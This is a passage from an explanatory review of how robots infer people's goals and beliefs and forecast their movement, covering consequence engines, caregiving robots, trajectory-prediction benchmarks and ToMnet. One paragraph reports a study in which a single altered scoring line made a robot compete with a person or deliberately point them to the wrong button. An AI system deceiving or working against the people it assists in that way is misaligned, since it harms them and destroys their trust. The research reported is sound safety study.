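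In their 2025 review, Hellou and colleagues found that robots use probabilistic models like these less often than other kinds, and that the models generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi had already implemented the 2017 model on Pepper, a humanoid robot designed for social settings. One person, the searcher, put a toy in one of two boxes and then either left the room or stayed. A second person moved the toy to the other box. The robot had to infer why the searcher then went back to the first box.

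The searcher's movement has two explanations, which the robot tells apart by tracking what the searcher could have seen. A searcher who was out of the room when the toy was moved probably wants it and is looking in the wrong place, so the robot should point to the box with the toy. One who watched it move presumably knows that the box is empty and so probably doesn't want the toy, in which case the robot should remark that the searcher isn't interested.

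Most of the evidence comes from 500 simulated paths, each with eight visits to a box. The share of visits on which the model inferred that the searcher held a false belief closely followed the true share. This is encouraging, but the model could match the overall share and still be wrong about individual visits. It was less successful at inferring whether the searcher wanted the toy. When the true rate of interest was 50%, the model did well if the researchers scored it only when the searcher stood beside a box. When they scored it at every position, it inferred interest only about 40% of the time or less. The model was therefore weakest while the searcher was still moving toward a box, which is when a robot would need the inference to stay out of the way.

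The simulated searcher also behaved exactly as the model assumed, always going to the box that followed from its beliefs and preferences. In the demonstration with the real robot, people acted out two scenes, and the robot's inferences were correct in both. These tests all measured inference about beliefs and preferences, without requiring the robot to keep out of anyone's way.

Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, adapted the model for longer tasks by dividing each task into smaller ones, such as collecting an item and delivering it. They tested this "hierarchical" model online with 110 people. Each participant worked with a virtual robot to tidy away a ball and a teddy bear. Fog then covered the scene and the program swapped the toys, which gave the participant a false belief about where each toy was.

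Each participant met one of four versions of the robot. The first took account of the participant's choice of toy and the false belief, so it reported the swap and asked what to do next. The second took account only of the belief, and reported the swap without asking. The third took account only of the choice, and the fourth of neither. Participants then rated the robot on seven-point scales, including how well they understood what it was doing and could predict its next move.

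The two versions that took account of beliefs scored higher on the combined measure of transparency than the two that did not, but did not differ significantly from each other. The results did not confirm the researchers' expectation that people would trust the most transparent robot most. Trust differed significantly only between the version that used beliefs alone and the version that used neither.

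These results concern users' impressions. Only the first two versions mentioned the swap, so it makes sense that people found them better at explaining what had changed. Participants also stated their preference by clicking on a choice, so the robot did not have to infer it from movement, and because the robot was virtual, there was no risk of a collision. The study gives some evidence that people understand a robot better when it tells them about their mistakes, but it doesn't show that the robot could have predicted where they would walk.

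### People who change their minds

A robot that is 95% sure of a person's goal may be slow to notice when the goal changes. Suppose the resident takes three steps towards the table, then three back towards the window, with the likelihoods now reversed. A model that assumes the goal is fixed gives all six steps equal weight, so it ends at 50% for each place. A model that allows a 10% chance of a switch before each step ends at 80% for the window. However, it is slightly less confident when the resident doesn't change course, reaching 90% for the table after the first three steps instead of 95%.

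Forgetting earlier actions works well for walking, but it can discard useful evidence in a longer task. Someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew still needs the vegetables. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that keeps several candidate sets of past actions that might still be relevant. When none of the sets fits any goal, the robot infers that the person has switched goals. It then looks for past actions that could serve a new goal. It chooses its own next action to be useful while leaving the person with steps that will reveal what she is making.

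The researchers tested it on 30 recipes. Simulated cooks switched from one recipe to another, covering all 870 ordered pairs, and some of them made a mistake on 10% of their steps. After a switch, the robot settled on the new recipe sooner than the main alternative, which updates its probabilities much as the calculation above does. It also wasted fewer steps. These tests measured prediction and efficiency but, again, not physical safety.

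In the trial with a physical robot, the only human cook was one of the researchers. The cook started a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The new method detected the switch when the cook put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, while the alternative performed poorly until the final step. The cook announced each action aloud, so the trial did not test whether the robot could recognise actions by watching. The human and robot also took strict turns, so they could not both reach for the same bowl at once.

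The method assumes that its list contains every possible goal. If a person began something that wasn't on the list, her actions would stop fitting any recipe, and the robot would infer that she had switched to another recipe on the list. It would then look for the closest match, when it would be safer to treat her goal as unknown.

### When people are not noisily rational

The choice formula allows for random mistakes, and roboticists call a person modelled this way "noisily rational". But people also depart from the best choice in consistent directions. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of choosing between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, so with any positive β the formula predicts that more than half of people will take it. Most people prefer the certain $100. No setting of β can correct this,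 because even lowering it to zero predicts an even split.

Kwon and colleagues replaced the standard values with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge probabilities in predictable ways. Their user studies supported the claim that this model predicts risky choices more accurately.

A consistent bias can be more dangerous than random wandering because every step is evidence for the same wrong goal. Suppose the resident is afraid of falling and takes a longer route to the table so that she can keep a hand on the counter. Her first three steps lead towards the window. If the robot's model gives each step a likelihood of 0.3 if she is going to the table and 0.8 if she is going to the window, the robot will assign a 95% probability to the window. The model includes the table as a possible goal, but it leaves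 out the value she places on having something to hold.

Habit can mislead a robot that infers people's goals from what they believe. Suppose a woman watched her carer move her glasses but goes to the table anyway, because she has always kept them there. A robot that reasoned as Pepper did would conclude that she doesn't want them. It might still predict her path to the table correctly, but it wouldn't expect her to turn back when she remembered that the glasses had been moved.

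Inattention is a more direct threat. In their 2017 model, Baker and colleagues assumed that people notice everything in their line of sight. A resident who is talking to someone may look straight at her glasses on the windowsill without noticing them, and the robot would then predict that she will go to the window. The assumption is riskiest when the robot itself is in view. If the robot treats one glance in its direction as proof that she has seen it, it may predict that she will keep out of its way when she doesn't know it is there.

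Researchers can model people as imperfect planners. In their review, Hellou and colleagues describe a program by Zhi-Xuan and others that assumes people plan with limited foresight and sometimes fail. In one simulated maze, an agent needed keys to open the doors between it and several gems. The program could infer which gem the agent wanted even when the agent's plan failed. This approach accounts for planning mistakes, but habit and inattention would need their own models, and each added model would give the robot more explanations to choose between for the same few steps.

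### The cost of more goals and beliefs

If a robot infers only a person's goals, the computation grows in proportion to the number of possible goals, and *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* notes that a computer can handle the goals in parallel. Inferring beliefs as well multiplies the computation. If each of five objects could be in any of six places, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible arrangements, and with ten goals the robot has 77,760 combinations to consider. Baker and colleagues needed only 24 arrangements for their food carts. They acknowledge that exact planning with uncertain beliefs is impractical in general, although approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states.

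Designers can reduce the computation by tracking the person's beliefs only about things that affect her route. If only the glasses matter, the same kitchen has six arrangements and 60 combinations. But the designers may leave out the object she is about to look for, which is another form of the missing-goal problem.

Ghose and colleagues found that the steps in their recipes could be ordered in too many ways for an exact calculation, so they trained a classifier on 300,000 sample sequences instead. It picked the right recipe for 86.8% of the sequences held back for testing. Even with this approximation and a powerful graphics card, the robot took two to five seconds to choose each action. That delay is acceptable when two cooks take turns, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 to 8 m in that time.

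Much of that delay came from planning the robot's own moves several steps ahead, which a robot that only needs to predict where a person will walk can skip. In a kitchen with a fixed layout, it can also compute the shortest routes to every goal in advance, so each new step requires only a quick lookup and a multiplication per goal. The stored routes may no longer be correct if an obstacle, such as a chair, is left in the way.

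## Simulating other people inside the robot

Once a robot has used inverse planning to infer a person's goal, it can simulate each of its own possible next moves before choosing one. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, developed this approach with colleagues and calls the system a "consequence engine". In the nursing home kitchen, the care robot might simulate driving on, waiting, and passing behind the resident. If only driving on ends in a simulated collision, the robot can rule that move out.

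### How the consequence engine works

The engine runs in a loop. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of nearby people and objects, which the engine copies into a simulator. The engine then simulates one action the robot could perform, along with the likely movements of everyone else. An evaluator scores the outcome for the robot and for the others. Once every candidate action has a score, the robot's ordinary control program uses the scores to choose what to do.

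*Experiments in artificial culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2022) reports that the engine typically tests 30 actions, simulates 10 seconds of each and repeats the cycle every half second. The simulator therefore has to cover 300 seconds of movement per cycle, which means running 600 times faster than real time.

In a post on the robotics site Robohub, Winfield stresses that the engine runs alongside the robot's controller and does not control the robot itself. It blocks actions that score badly. Some versions also recommend actions, which makes a wrong prediction more dangerous because it can send the robot towards someone.

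*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) illustrates this with a person walking towards a hole she hasn't noticed. The engine scores the danger of each outcome as 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into her path | 4 | 4 |
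| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for her, which here is to turn right and bump into her on purpose.

This rule treats the forecast as certain. Suppose she has only a probability p of falling in if the robot stands still. Her expected danger score is then 10p, compared with 4 for a collision, so bumping into her makes sense only if p is above 40%. If she is frail and a collision scores 8, the threshold rises to 80%.

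### A simple rule or a copy of the robot

The engine needs a model of how other people will move, and Winfield describes two options. The robot can use a simple rule, for example that people keep the same speed and direction unless something gets in their way. Or it can model another agent as a copy of itself, by running its whole engine from that agent's position.

All of Winfield's safety experiments used the simple rule. The copying method appeared in a test of imitation, in which one robot watched another take a detour. If the direct route had been open, the watching robot inferred that the detour was deliberate and imitated it. If an obstacle had blocked the direct route, the watching robot ignored the detour and went straight to the goal.

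Simulating another agent takes a lot of computation when that agent is also making predictions. If the robot tests 30 actions and simulates the other agent testing 30 responses to each, it needs 900 simulations. If each simulation covers 10 seconds and runs at 600 times real time, all 900 would take 15 seconds to run, even with the other agent making only one decision.

### Five proxy humans in a corridor

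In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) tested whether the engine could keep a robot away from others in a crowded corridor. They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots with a top speed of about 0.1 m/s, in an arena 2.2 m long and 1 m wide. One robot had to cross the arena while five others, standing in for people, wandered about. The crossing robot updated its simulations every 0.5 seconds and tried to keep the others at least 0.22 m away. They compared it with a reactive robot, which drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away.

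| | Reactive robot | Robot with engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time with another robot inside 0.22 m, real robots (54 runs) | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Time with another robot inside 0.22 m, simulation (88 runs) | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance travelled, real robots | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Crossing time, real robots | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

With real robots, the engine reduced intrusions from about five seconds per crossing to a little over half a second, but made the route 37% longer and the crossing 61% slower. Winfield's later overview says that intrusions fell to zero, but these figures show that a few remained.

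The comparison favors the engine because the reactive robot wasn't programmed to keep a gap of 0.22 m, though it too avoided actual collisions. A fairer baseline would have used the same position data for speed and separation monitoring.

The engine also had nearly perfect information. An external motion-capture system gave it everyone's position, and its simulated proxies ran the same control code as the real ones. Looking further ahead still did not always help. Errors grew with time, and Blum and colleagues point out that a robot simulating far enough into the future would find danger in every action and never move. They limited each simulation to between 7.5 and 15 seconds.

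In the half second between updates, an e-puck at top speed moves 5 cm, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 80 cm. An engine that updated at the same rate around people would have much less chance to correct a mistake.

### When both sides are predicting

The proxies in the corridor had no model of the robot. In the pedestrian experiment, Winfield's team gave two robots a simulation engine each and sent them towards each other. Each engine predicted that the other robot would continue in a straight line unless it met an obstacle. In four of five runs, one robot turned first and they passed easily. In the other run, both turned into each other's path at the same moment and had to shuffle about before getting past, as people sometimes do on a pavement.

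Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) reports that the robots reached an impasse in 10–20% of simulated trials. In one example, each robot turned five times before they got past each other. Winfield did not yet know what had ended the impasse.

Both robots made a wrong prediction, but they avoided a collision because they kept updating. This fits Jung's recommendation that designers concentrate on helping robots repair an interaction when expectations fail. However, repair takes time, and a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s close 1.3 m in half a second. That is more than the 1.09 m protective separation distance calculated earlier, so they might collide before they get a second turn, let alone a fifth.

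Modelling the other robot as an exact copy wouldn't necessarily solve this. Two identical robots in mirror-image positions could make the same calculation and choose the same side of the corridor. They would need some difference between them, or a rule such as "keep left", to break the tie.

### Blocking the way to danger

Winfield and colleagues also tested the hole example, using e-puck robots and a virtual hole 60 cm square. The proxy human couldn't detect the hole and headed straight for it. In every run, the robot with the engine left its own route to cut the proxy off, which triggered the proxy's obstacle avoidance and turned it away from the hole.

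Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, repeated the test with two NAO robots, which are small humanoids. The rescuer inferred the proxy's goal from the direction of its gaze. It then scored the proxy's safety by its predicted final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous place:

safety = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25))).

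The score is 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. When it was 0.75 or lower, at about 36 cm or less, the rescuer ignored its own safety and any orders. In all five trials, it went to block the proxy, even though this took it closer to the danger than the proxy came. In five more trials, the proxy ordered it to go elsewhere, and it blocked the proxy before obeying.

The researchers made the rescue fairly easy. The rescuer's top speed was 0.08 m/s and the proxy's was 0.03 m/s. The proxy also always stopped when the two came within 0.5 m of each other, whereas a person might walk around the rescuer or trip over it.

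The results were much worse when two proxies were in danger. According to Winfield's blog post on the e-puck tests (2014), the robot saved one proxy in 16 of 33 runs, both in three and neither in 14. It had enough time to save one, but it often started towards one proxy, detected the danger to the other and changed direction. When the team repeated the test with humanoids, the robot switched targets in three of five trials.

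The robot's predictions could have been perfectly accurate in those 14 failures. Both proxies were heading for the hole, but the robot had no way to stick with a decision. One remedy would be to make the robot finish a rescue unless the situation changed substantially. The humanoids' software already required the best action to beat the next best by 0.2 before it intervened, but this didn't prevent the switching.

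In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) sought stronger guarantees by rebuilding the engine in a simulated world of 25 squares and using a program to check every possible sequence of events. They could not prove that the two simulated people would never fall into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a person. They did prove that a person would never fall in if the robot had registered both the danger and a safe path to that person, but the proof does not cover cases where the robot fails to notice someone.

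Good predictions can also serve a harmful purpose. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) programmed a humanoid robot to show a human proxy which of two buttons earned a reward. Changing one line of the scoring code made the robot compete for the reward instead. Another change to the same line made it point the proxy to the wrong button. The prediction code was identical in all three versions.

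### A robot that expects someone to trip

Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, used a similar method to stop people from tripping. Their wheeled robot, Shadow, watches a person who is about to cross a room with a ball on the floor. It treats each object in her field of view as a possible destination and plans a route to each that avoids only the obstacles she can see. It then simulates her walking that route with all the real obstacles in place. If she hits the ball in the simulation, the robot simulates its own possible moves and looks for one that would make her change course. It has no loudspeaker, so it can warn her only by driving to a spot where she will see it and walk around it.

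The researchers ran 180 simulations with different starting positions. They discarded 13 in which the robot detected no intention. In the other 167, it correctly judged whether there was a danger 79.64% of the time. All its mistakes were false alarms, caused mainly by sensor noise and inaccurate sizes for the simulated bodies and obstacles. When the robot detected a collision, it found a move to prevent it in 85.18% of cases, taking 0.75 seconds on average.

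It is encouraging that the robot missed no dangers, but the percentages imply that the 167 runs included only about 54 real dangers. With a sample that small, a true miss rate of 5% is plausible. The discarded runs could also include missed dangers. The simulated person was always walking to the couch, so whenever the robot detected no intention, it had failed to predict her action, and if the ball was in her way, it had missed a danger.

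About 34 of the 88 alarms were false. These matter more than false alarms from a loudspeaker would, because this robot responds by driving towards someone's path. The simulated person walked at only 0.5 m/s and covered 37 cm in the average reaction time. At 1.6 m/s she would cover 1.2 m in that time, and the robot would still have to drive into position.

Zapata and colleagues also tested the robot with people. Six participants used a joystick to steer a simulated walker, with a view that hid the ball, and all six avoided the ball once the robot appeared. Five others crossed a real room while reading a sheet of paper. They had been told to ignore a backpack on the floor. The robot moved close to the backpack each time, and all five changed course or carried on safely, with varying degrees of surprise. Five successes in five trials are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as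 45%.

The method also assumes that the person will notice the robot, even though she is in danger because she isn't looking where she is going. If she doesn't notice it, she may trip over the robot instead of the backpack.

### What proxy humans can and cannot show

Proxy humans let researchers stage dangerous encounters repeatedly without putting anyone at risk. Researchers can use them to check whether the software runs fast enough and makes sensible decisions. For example, the robot's switching between two proxies came from a fault in its own program, which would probably also affect rescues of real people.

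Proxies cannot show how well a robot predicts people when the researchers have programmed both the proxy and the robot's model of it. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour is vastly more complex than that of their proxies. They compare the proxies to pedestrians absorbed in their phones, and cite research in which simple rules reproduced the movement of people on pavements and in panicking crowds. This defence is reasonable for a corridor but weaker for a kitchen, where people turn, bend, reach and stop to talk. Testing how well a robot predicts people requires experiments with human participants, such as *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026).

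### When people are not like the robot

Zapata and colleagues call their approach "like-me" simulation because the robot models people with the same machinery it uses to plan for itself. Shadow can only drive to objects it sees, so its simulated people can only walk to objects they see. The simulated people never step over a ball or turn back for something they forgot.

The robot accounts for people seeing less than it does by restricting the simulated person's view. Because it can't measure where the real person is looking, it tries several vertical gaze angles. But it still assumes, as Baker and colleagues' model did, that the person notices everything in view.

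Winfield argues that a robot can model a person at a basic level because both sense and act on the physical world, but accepts that theory of mind works best between members of the same species. An elderly person may also have a completely wrong idea of how her care robot behaves. If the robot modelled her as a copy of itself, it would wrongly assume she knew about its braking and sensors, and might expect her to wait when she is about to step out.

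Engineers can avoid writing these assumptions by hand if the robot learns its simulator from data. Hu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *NavThinker*, trained a model to imagine how a scene and the people in it would change if the robot went forward, turned left, turned right or stopped. In a benchmark with simulated people, their robot reached its goal in 59.5% of runs, compared with 37.4% for ORCA, a rule-based method that reacts to what it currently observes. Their rates of collision with people were almost the same, at 39.1% and 39.8%. In a second set of buildings that had not been used for training, the robot's success rate fell to 47.3%. Hu and colleagues also ran the system on a real four-legged robot.

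## Learned forecasts of where people will move

Engineers can also train a program on recordings of people walking, so that it forecasts a person's positions over the next few seconds without a list of goals or a simulation of the person's decisions. Researchers call this task trajectory prediction. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,972 publications in the field from 2020 to 2025.

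### From tracked positions to possible futures

A detector finds each person in the robot's camera images or laser scans, and a tracker links the detections into a list of positions over time. In the standard test, the forecasting program receives eight positions covering 3.2 seconds and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. Because a person may continue on the same path, turn or stop, most recent programs produce several possible paths, often with a probability for each.

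These probabilities matter even when one future is much more likely than the others. Suppose a program gives the resident at the kitchen counter a 70% chance of staying there, 20% of walking to the table and 10% of walking to the window. The chance that she is in the care robot's way as it passes is 1% if she stays, 90% if she walks to the table and 5% if she walks to the window. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 19%. A robot that used only the most likely future would estimate 1%.

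The older methods used rules instead of training. In the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár introduced in 1995, people move like particles that goals attract and obstacles repel. In simplified form,

acceleration = (v_desired − v) / τ + pushes from nearby people and obstacles,

where v is the person's velocity, v_desired points towards her goal at her preferred speed, and τ sets how quickly she adjusts. The model can describe people swerving round each other, but somebody has to tell it where they are going.

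Social-LSTM (2016) replaced the hand-written forces with a recurrent neural network, which reads each person's positions one at a time and keeps a running summary. The network shares these summaries between people who are close together. According to Finet and colleagues, Social-LSTM's average error was substantially lower than the social force model's. Social GAN (2018) used random numbers to generate several paths, while a second network learned to tell these paths from real ones.

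Recurrent networks tend to lose early information as sequences get longer. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, avoid this by comparing all moments and all people directly, but the computation grows with the square of the number of items compared. Diffusion models start with random paths and remove the noise in steps, which may be too slow for a moving robot if there are hundreds of steps. Newer "flow" models such as MoFlow (2025) can produce a forecast in one step.

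### The Human Scene Transformer

*Robots That Can See* (Salzmann, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents the Human Scene Transformer, which uses up to two seconds of history to forecast people's movement over the next four seconds. It was built for robots in places such as offices, hospitals and care homes, where people appear suddenly from behind corners and doors.

The transformer predicts where people will move using their positions, body poses and head directions. A separate program estimates the three-dimensional location of 33 points on each person's body from the robot's camera images, and works out which way the head is facing from the line between the ears and the eyes. The transformer treats missing measurements and all future positions as blanks, then fills in the future positions using the data it has about everyone in the scene.

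The program outputs a set of possible futures for the whole scene, each with a probability. Each future gives every person's position at each moment as a central estimate with a spread around it. Because a future covers everyone at once, its predictions can be consistent with each other. For example, two people walking straight at each other might both step aside in the same future. During training, the program adjusts whichever future came closest to what people really did, so the others can represent different outcomes.

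Salzmann and colleagues trained and tested their forecasting model on recordings that a mobile robot made indoors and outdoors. Of the paths the model predicted, the one closest to the person's actual path was off by 0.48 m on average, compared with 0.53 m for a similar model designed for traffic. The error was 0.57 m for a version of their model that ignored interactions between people.

When the program first detected someone, its error was three times as large as with a full two seconds of history. Body points reduced that error by up to 11%, which still left it more than two and a half times as large. In one example, a person had just come through a door, and the program's most likely forecast without body points was that the person would stand still. Adding them led it to forecast the direction of travel correctly.

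Posture is therefore most useful when a robot has least time to react, but it isn't always available. The program that detects body points produced results for only about half of the measurements of people within 7 m. Salzmann and colleagues also gave the transformer a laser scan of the surroundings, but this didn't help. They attribute this to the small dataset, which covers only 29 locations, and to the fact that a raw scan doesn't distinguish a door from a wall.

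### How researchers score a forecast

The usual score is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the forecast period:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖p̂_t − p_t‖,

where p̂_t is the predicted position at step t, p_t is the actual position and T is the number of steps. Final displacement error uses only the last step.

Neither score depends on the direction of the error, but that direction can determine whether anyone gets hurt. Suppose the resident is walking in a straight line towards the robot, and the robot's route runs parallel to hers, 0.4 m to the right from the robot's viewpoint. They will collide if their centres come within 0.5 m. The robot stops if it predicts that their centres will be less than 0.8 m apart as they pass.

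| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted path | 0.5 m to the left of her real path | 0.5 m to the right of her real path |
| ADE | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Final displacement error | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Gap the robot expects | 0.9 m | 0.1 m |
| Result | It drives on and hits her | It stops |

When a program predicts several paths, commonly 20, researchers usually score only the one closest to the path the person took. The ADE of that prediction is often written minADE. This score rewards a program for covering different possibilities, but a robot has to act before it knows which path was right.

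The number of guesses can change the score more than the choice of model does. In *EgoTraj-Bench*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested MoFlow and their own model, BiFlow, on recordings from a robot's camera.

| Guesses allowed | MoFlow's best error | BiFlow's best error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 m | 0.70 m |
| 5 | 0.46 m | 0.38 m |
| 10 | 0.31 m | 0.26 m |
| 20 | 0.21 m | 0.19 m |

The two models differ by 2 cm when each makes 20 guesses and by 14 cm when each makes one. With one guess, both models' errors are larger than the 0.45 m gap that the care robot would keep from someone it expected to stand still. Finet and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve instead of a single point on it, and checking whether models are well calibrated. They also note that leading models often differ by only a few centimetres, so sensor noise makes their ranking doubtful.

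All these are open-loop tests, which score forecasts on recorded data. In a closed-loop test, the robot acts on its forecasts among people or simulated people, so its mistakes affect what happens next. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) point out that displacement scores do not penalise collisions. They took a program that forecasts a car's own path and trained it in simulation to recover from its errors. Compared with training on recordings alone, this cut collision rates by up to 27.0% on one driving dataset and 79.5% at busy intersections in another. The other road users in the tests replayed recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

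### Why a straight line is hard to beat

The constant-velocity model assumes that a person keeps walking at the present speed and in the present direction. It needs no training and only two positions. If p_t is the latest position and p_(t−1) the one before, the forecast k steps ahead is

p_t + k × (p_t − p_(t−1)).

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared the constant velocity model with neural networks on ETH and UCY, the two most widely used collections of recordings. With a single guess, the constant velocity model had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.39 m, while the two best networks of the time had errors of 0.44 m and 0.45 m.

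They then gave it 20 guesses by adding random errors to the walking direction, which reduced the error of its best guess to 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for Social GAN. The random errors contained no information about the walkers, so this improvement shows how much a best-of-20 score can improve just from spreading out the guesses.

Schöller and colleagues looked for the reasons and found that earlier movement was almost redundant. When they cut a network's input from seven past movements to one, its error went from 0.42 m to 0.41 m. Information about neighbours did not help either, even when it included their true future positions. The networks had also learned patterns specific to particular places. People in one scene, outside a hotel, mostly walked at right angles to the people in the other four. A simple network trained on those four had an error of 1.59 m at the hotel. When the researchers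 fed it movements instead of map positions and rotated the training paths at random, the error fell to 0.30 m. The constant-velocity model, which needs no training, had an error of 0.27 m.

Later networks have smaller errors. On the same recordings, with 20 guesses, the Human Scene Transformer averages 0.21 m and MoFlow about 0.20 m. These figures can't be compared exactly with the 0.28 m because the procedures differ, but the error appears to have fallen by several centimetres.

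These averages mostly reflect people walking more or less straight. Schöller and colleagues' worst forecast in one scene was for a person who suddenly made a sharp turn, which they considered impossible to predict from past movement. The model also failed to follow people walking in curves. Simple arithmetic shows how large its errors can be after one second:

| What the person does | Constant-velocity forecast | Error after one second |
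|---|---|---|
| Turns 90° while walking at 1.6 m/s | She carries straight on | 2.3 m |
| Stops abruptly from 1.6 m/s | She carries straight on | 1.6 m |
| Starts walking, reaching 1.6 m/s after one second | She stands still | 0.8 m |
| Comes through a door | None until the robot has seen her twice | Undefined |

A forecast that assumes constant velocity fails when a person suddenly stops or starts moving. A stop is dangerous if the robot is heading for the space it expects the person to leave. The resident at the counter is an example of a start, because her velocity is zero until she turns round. Assuming constant acceleration instead does not solve the problem, because people soon stop speeding up or slowing down. Schöller and colleagues found that this assumption more than doubled the average error, to 0.84 m.

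The model is also sensitive to noise. If its two positions are 0.4 seconds apart and one is wrong by 5 cm, the estimated velocity is wrong by 0.125 m/s. With consecutive frames at 30 frames per second, the same error makes the velocity wrong by 1.5 m/s, nearly the speed of a brisk walk. Engineers therefore have to average over several frames, which makes the robot slower to register a real turn.

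### What the recordings leave out

The ETH and UCY datasets together contain 54.5 minutes of video from elevated cameras at five outdoor scenes. From that height, a camera can see almost everyone almost all the time. A robot's camera is lower, so one person can hide another. When two people cross, the tracker may swap their identities. If they are 1 m apart and positions are recorded every 0.4 seconds, each appears to jump sideways at 2.5 m/s. The robot's own movement also adds errors. If the robot misjudges its heading by 2°, it misplaces a person 5 m away by 17 cm.

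Liu, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of such problems. In simulated first-person views of the ETH and UCY scenes, MoFlow's best-of-20 error rose from about 0.20 m to 0.67 m. They also assembled 210 minutes of real recordings in which a moving robot's view supplied people's past positions and overhead cameras supplied their true future positions. On average, 37% of the past positions were missing or unusable. MoFlow's error on these recordings was only 0.21 m, but the setting was different and the processing more careful, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much a real robot's view adds to the error.

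The selection rules made this test easier than forecasting movement in a kitchen would be. Liu, Zhou and colleagues kept only people with at least three usable past positions, which excludes someone who has just stepped out from behind a corner. They also treated any estimated speed of 2 m/s or more as a tracking fault. This removes many real faults but can also remove people who are running.

The recordings these programs learn from may not include the people a care robot will meet. Finet and colleagues' table of two dozen datasets covers university campuses, shopping streets, road junctions, a railway station and laboratories. It compares their length, crowd density and annotations, but not the walkers' ages or how many used wheelchairs or walking frames. Children and wheelchair users are probably scarce in many of them, so a low average error would not show whether a program forecasts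 their movements well. A program that has learned to forecast movement from the legs of walking adults may misjudge where a wheelchair user will go, because her legs stay still as she moves. A difference between the behaviour in a model's training data and the behaviour it has to forecast in use is called distribution shift.

The ETH and UCY recordings also have no robot in them, and people move differently near robots. Finet and colleagues recommend testing forecasting programs on data collected with a robot present.

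### A network that learned about false beliefs

None of these programs represents what a person believes. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, set out to train one that would, without writing down rules about how beliefs lead to actions. Their network, ToMnet, observes an agent and predicts what it will do. It has three parts:

- The character net summarises how the agent behaved in earlier episodes.
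- The mental state net summarises what it has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction net combines both summaries with the present scene to forecast the agent's next move, the object it will pick up and the squares it will visit.

The agents were computer programs moving around an 11-by-11 grid. In the test of false belief, each agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around it and had to reach a star before collecting its favourite coloured object. When it reached the star, the objects had a 10% chance of swapping places. If they swapped out of its sight, the agent still based its next move on where its favourite had been.

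ToMnet was given the whole grid, including the swap. After training on 40 agents, it correctly predicted that 40 new ones would act on their outdated information. It showed the same pattern even when its training had included no swaps, so it had not just memorised what agents do after a swap. It was less precise about how far the agents could see, and overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them.

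This is the problem of the glasses on the windowsill, and ToMnet solved it without being programmed with a theory of belief. But it had a perfect view of a tiny world, and it predicted the kind of agent it had trained on better than other kinds. It never trained on people.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a second version that explicitly predicted agents' beliefs, and trained it on the agents' own reports of where they thought each object was. The researchers acknowledge that this probably won't scale, because people don't continuously report their beliefs, and no program can predict a person's beliefs about everything.

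Some later work tries to do without such records. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) builds on the idea that a system could learn about others' beliefs from its own. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) infers beliefs from behaviour alone. On tests based on written stories, its method often predicted actions at least as well as methods that had used belief labels, though it was not always the best at identifying the beliefs. *ToMCAT* (2025) combines a ToMnet with a diffusion model to help artificial agents work in teams. A case study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) examines the limits of a ToMnet-like system and calls for a "paradigm shift" in the underlying methods. Success in grids and stories is weak evidence that these methods would work in a kitchen, where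 a robot must first work out from partial views what a person has seen.

### How much a one-second forecast needs to know about minds

The Human Scene Transformer can learn that people who drop a shoulder and shift their weight tend to turn. It does not represent a resident's glasses or where the resident thinks the glasses are. Finet and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Makansi and others, which found that leading forecasting models mostly extend each person's own movement and make little use of interactions with others. Their forecasts may therefore reflect posture and momentum rather than an understanding of intentions.

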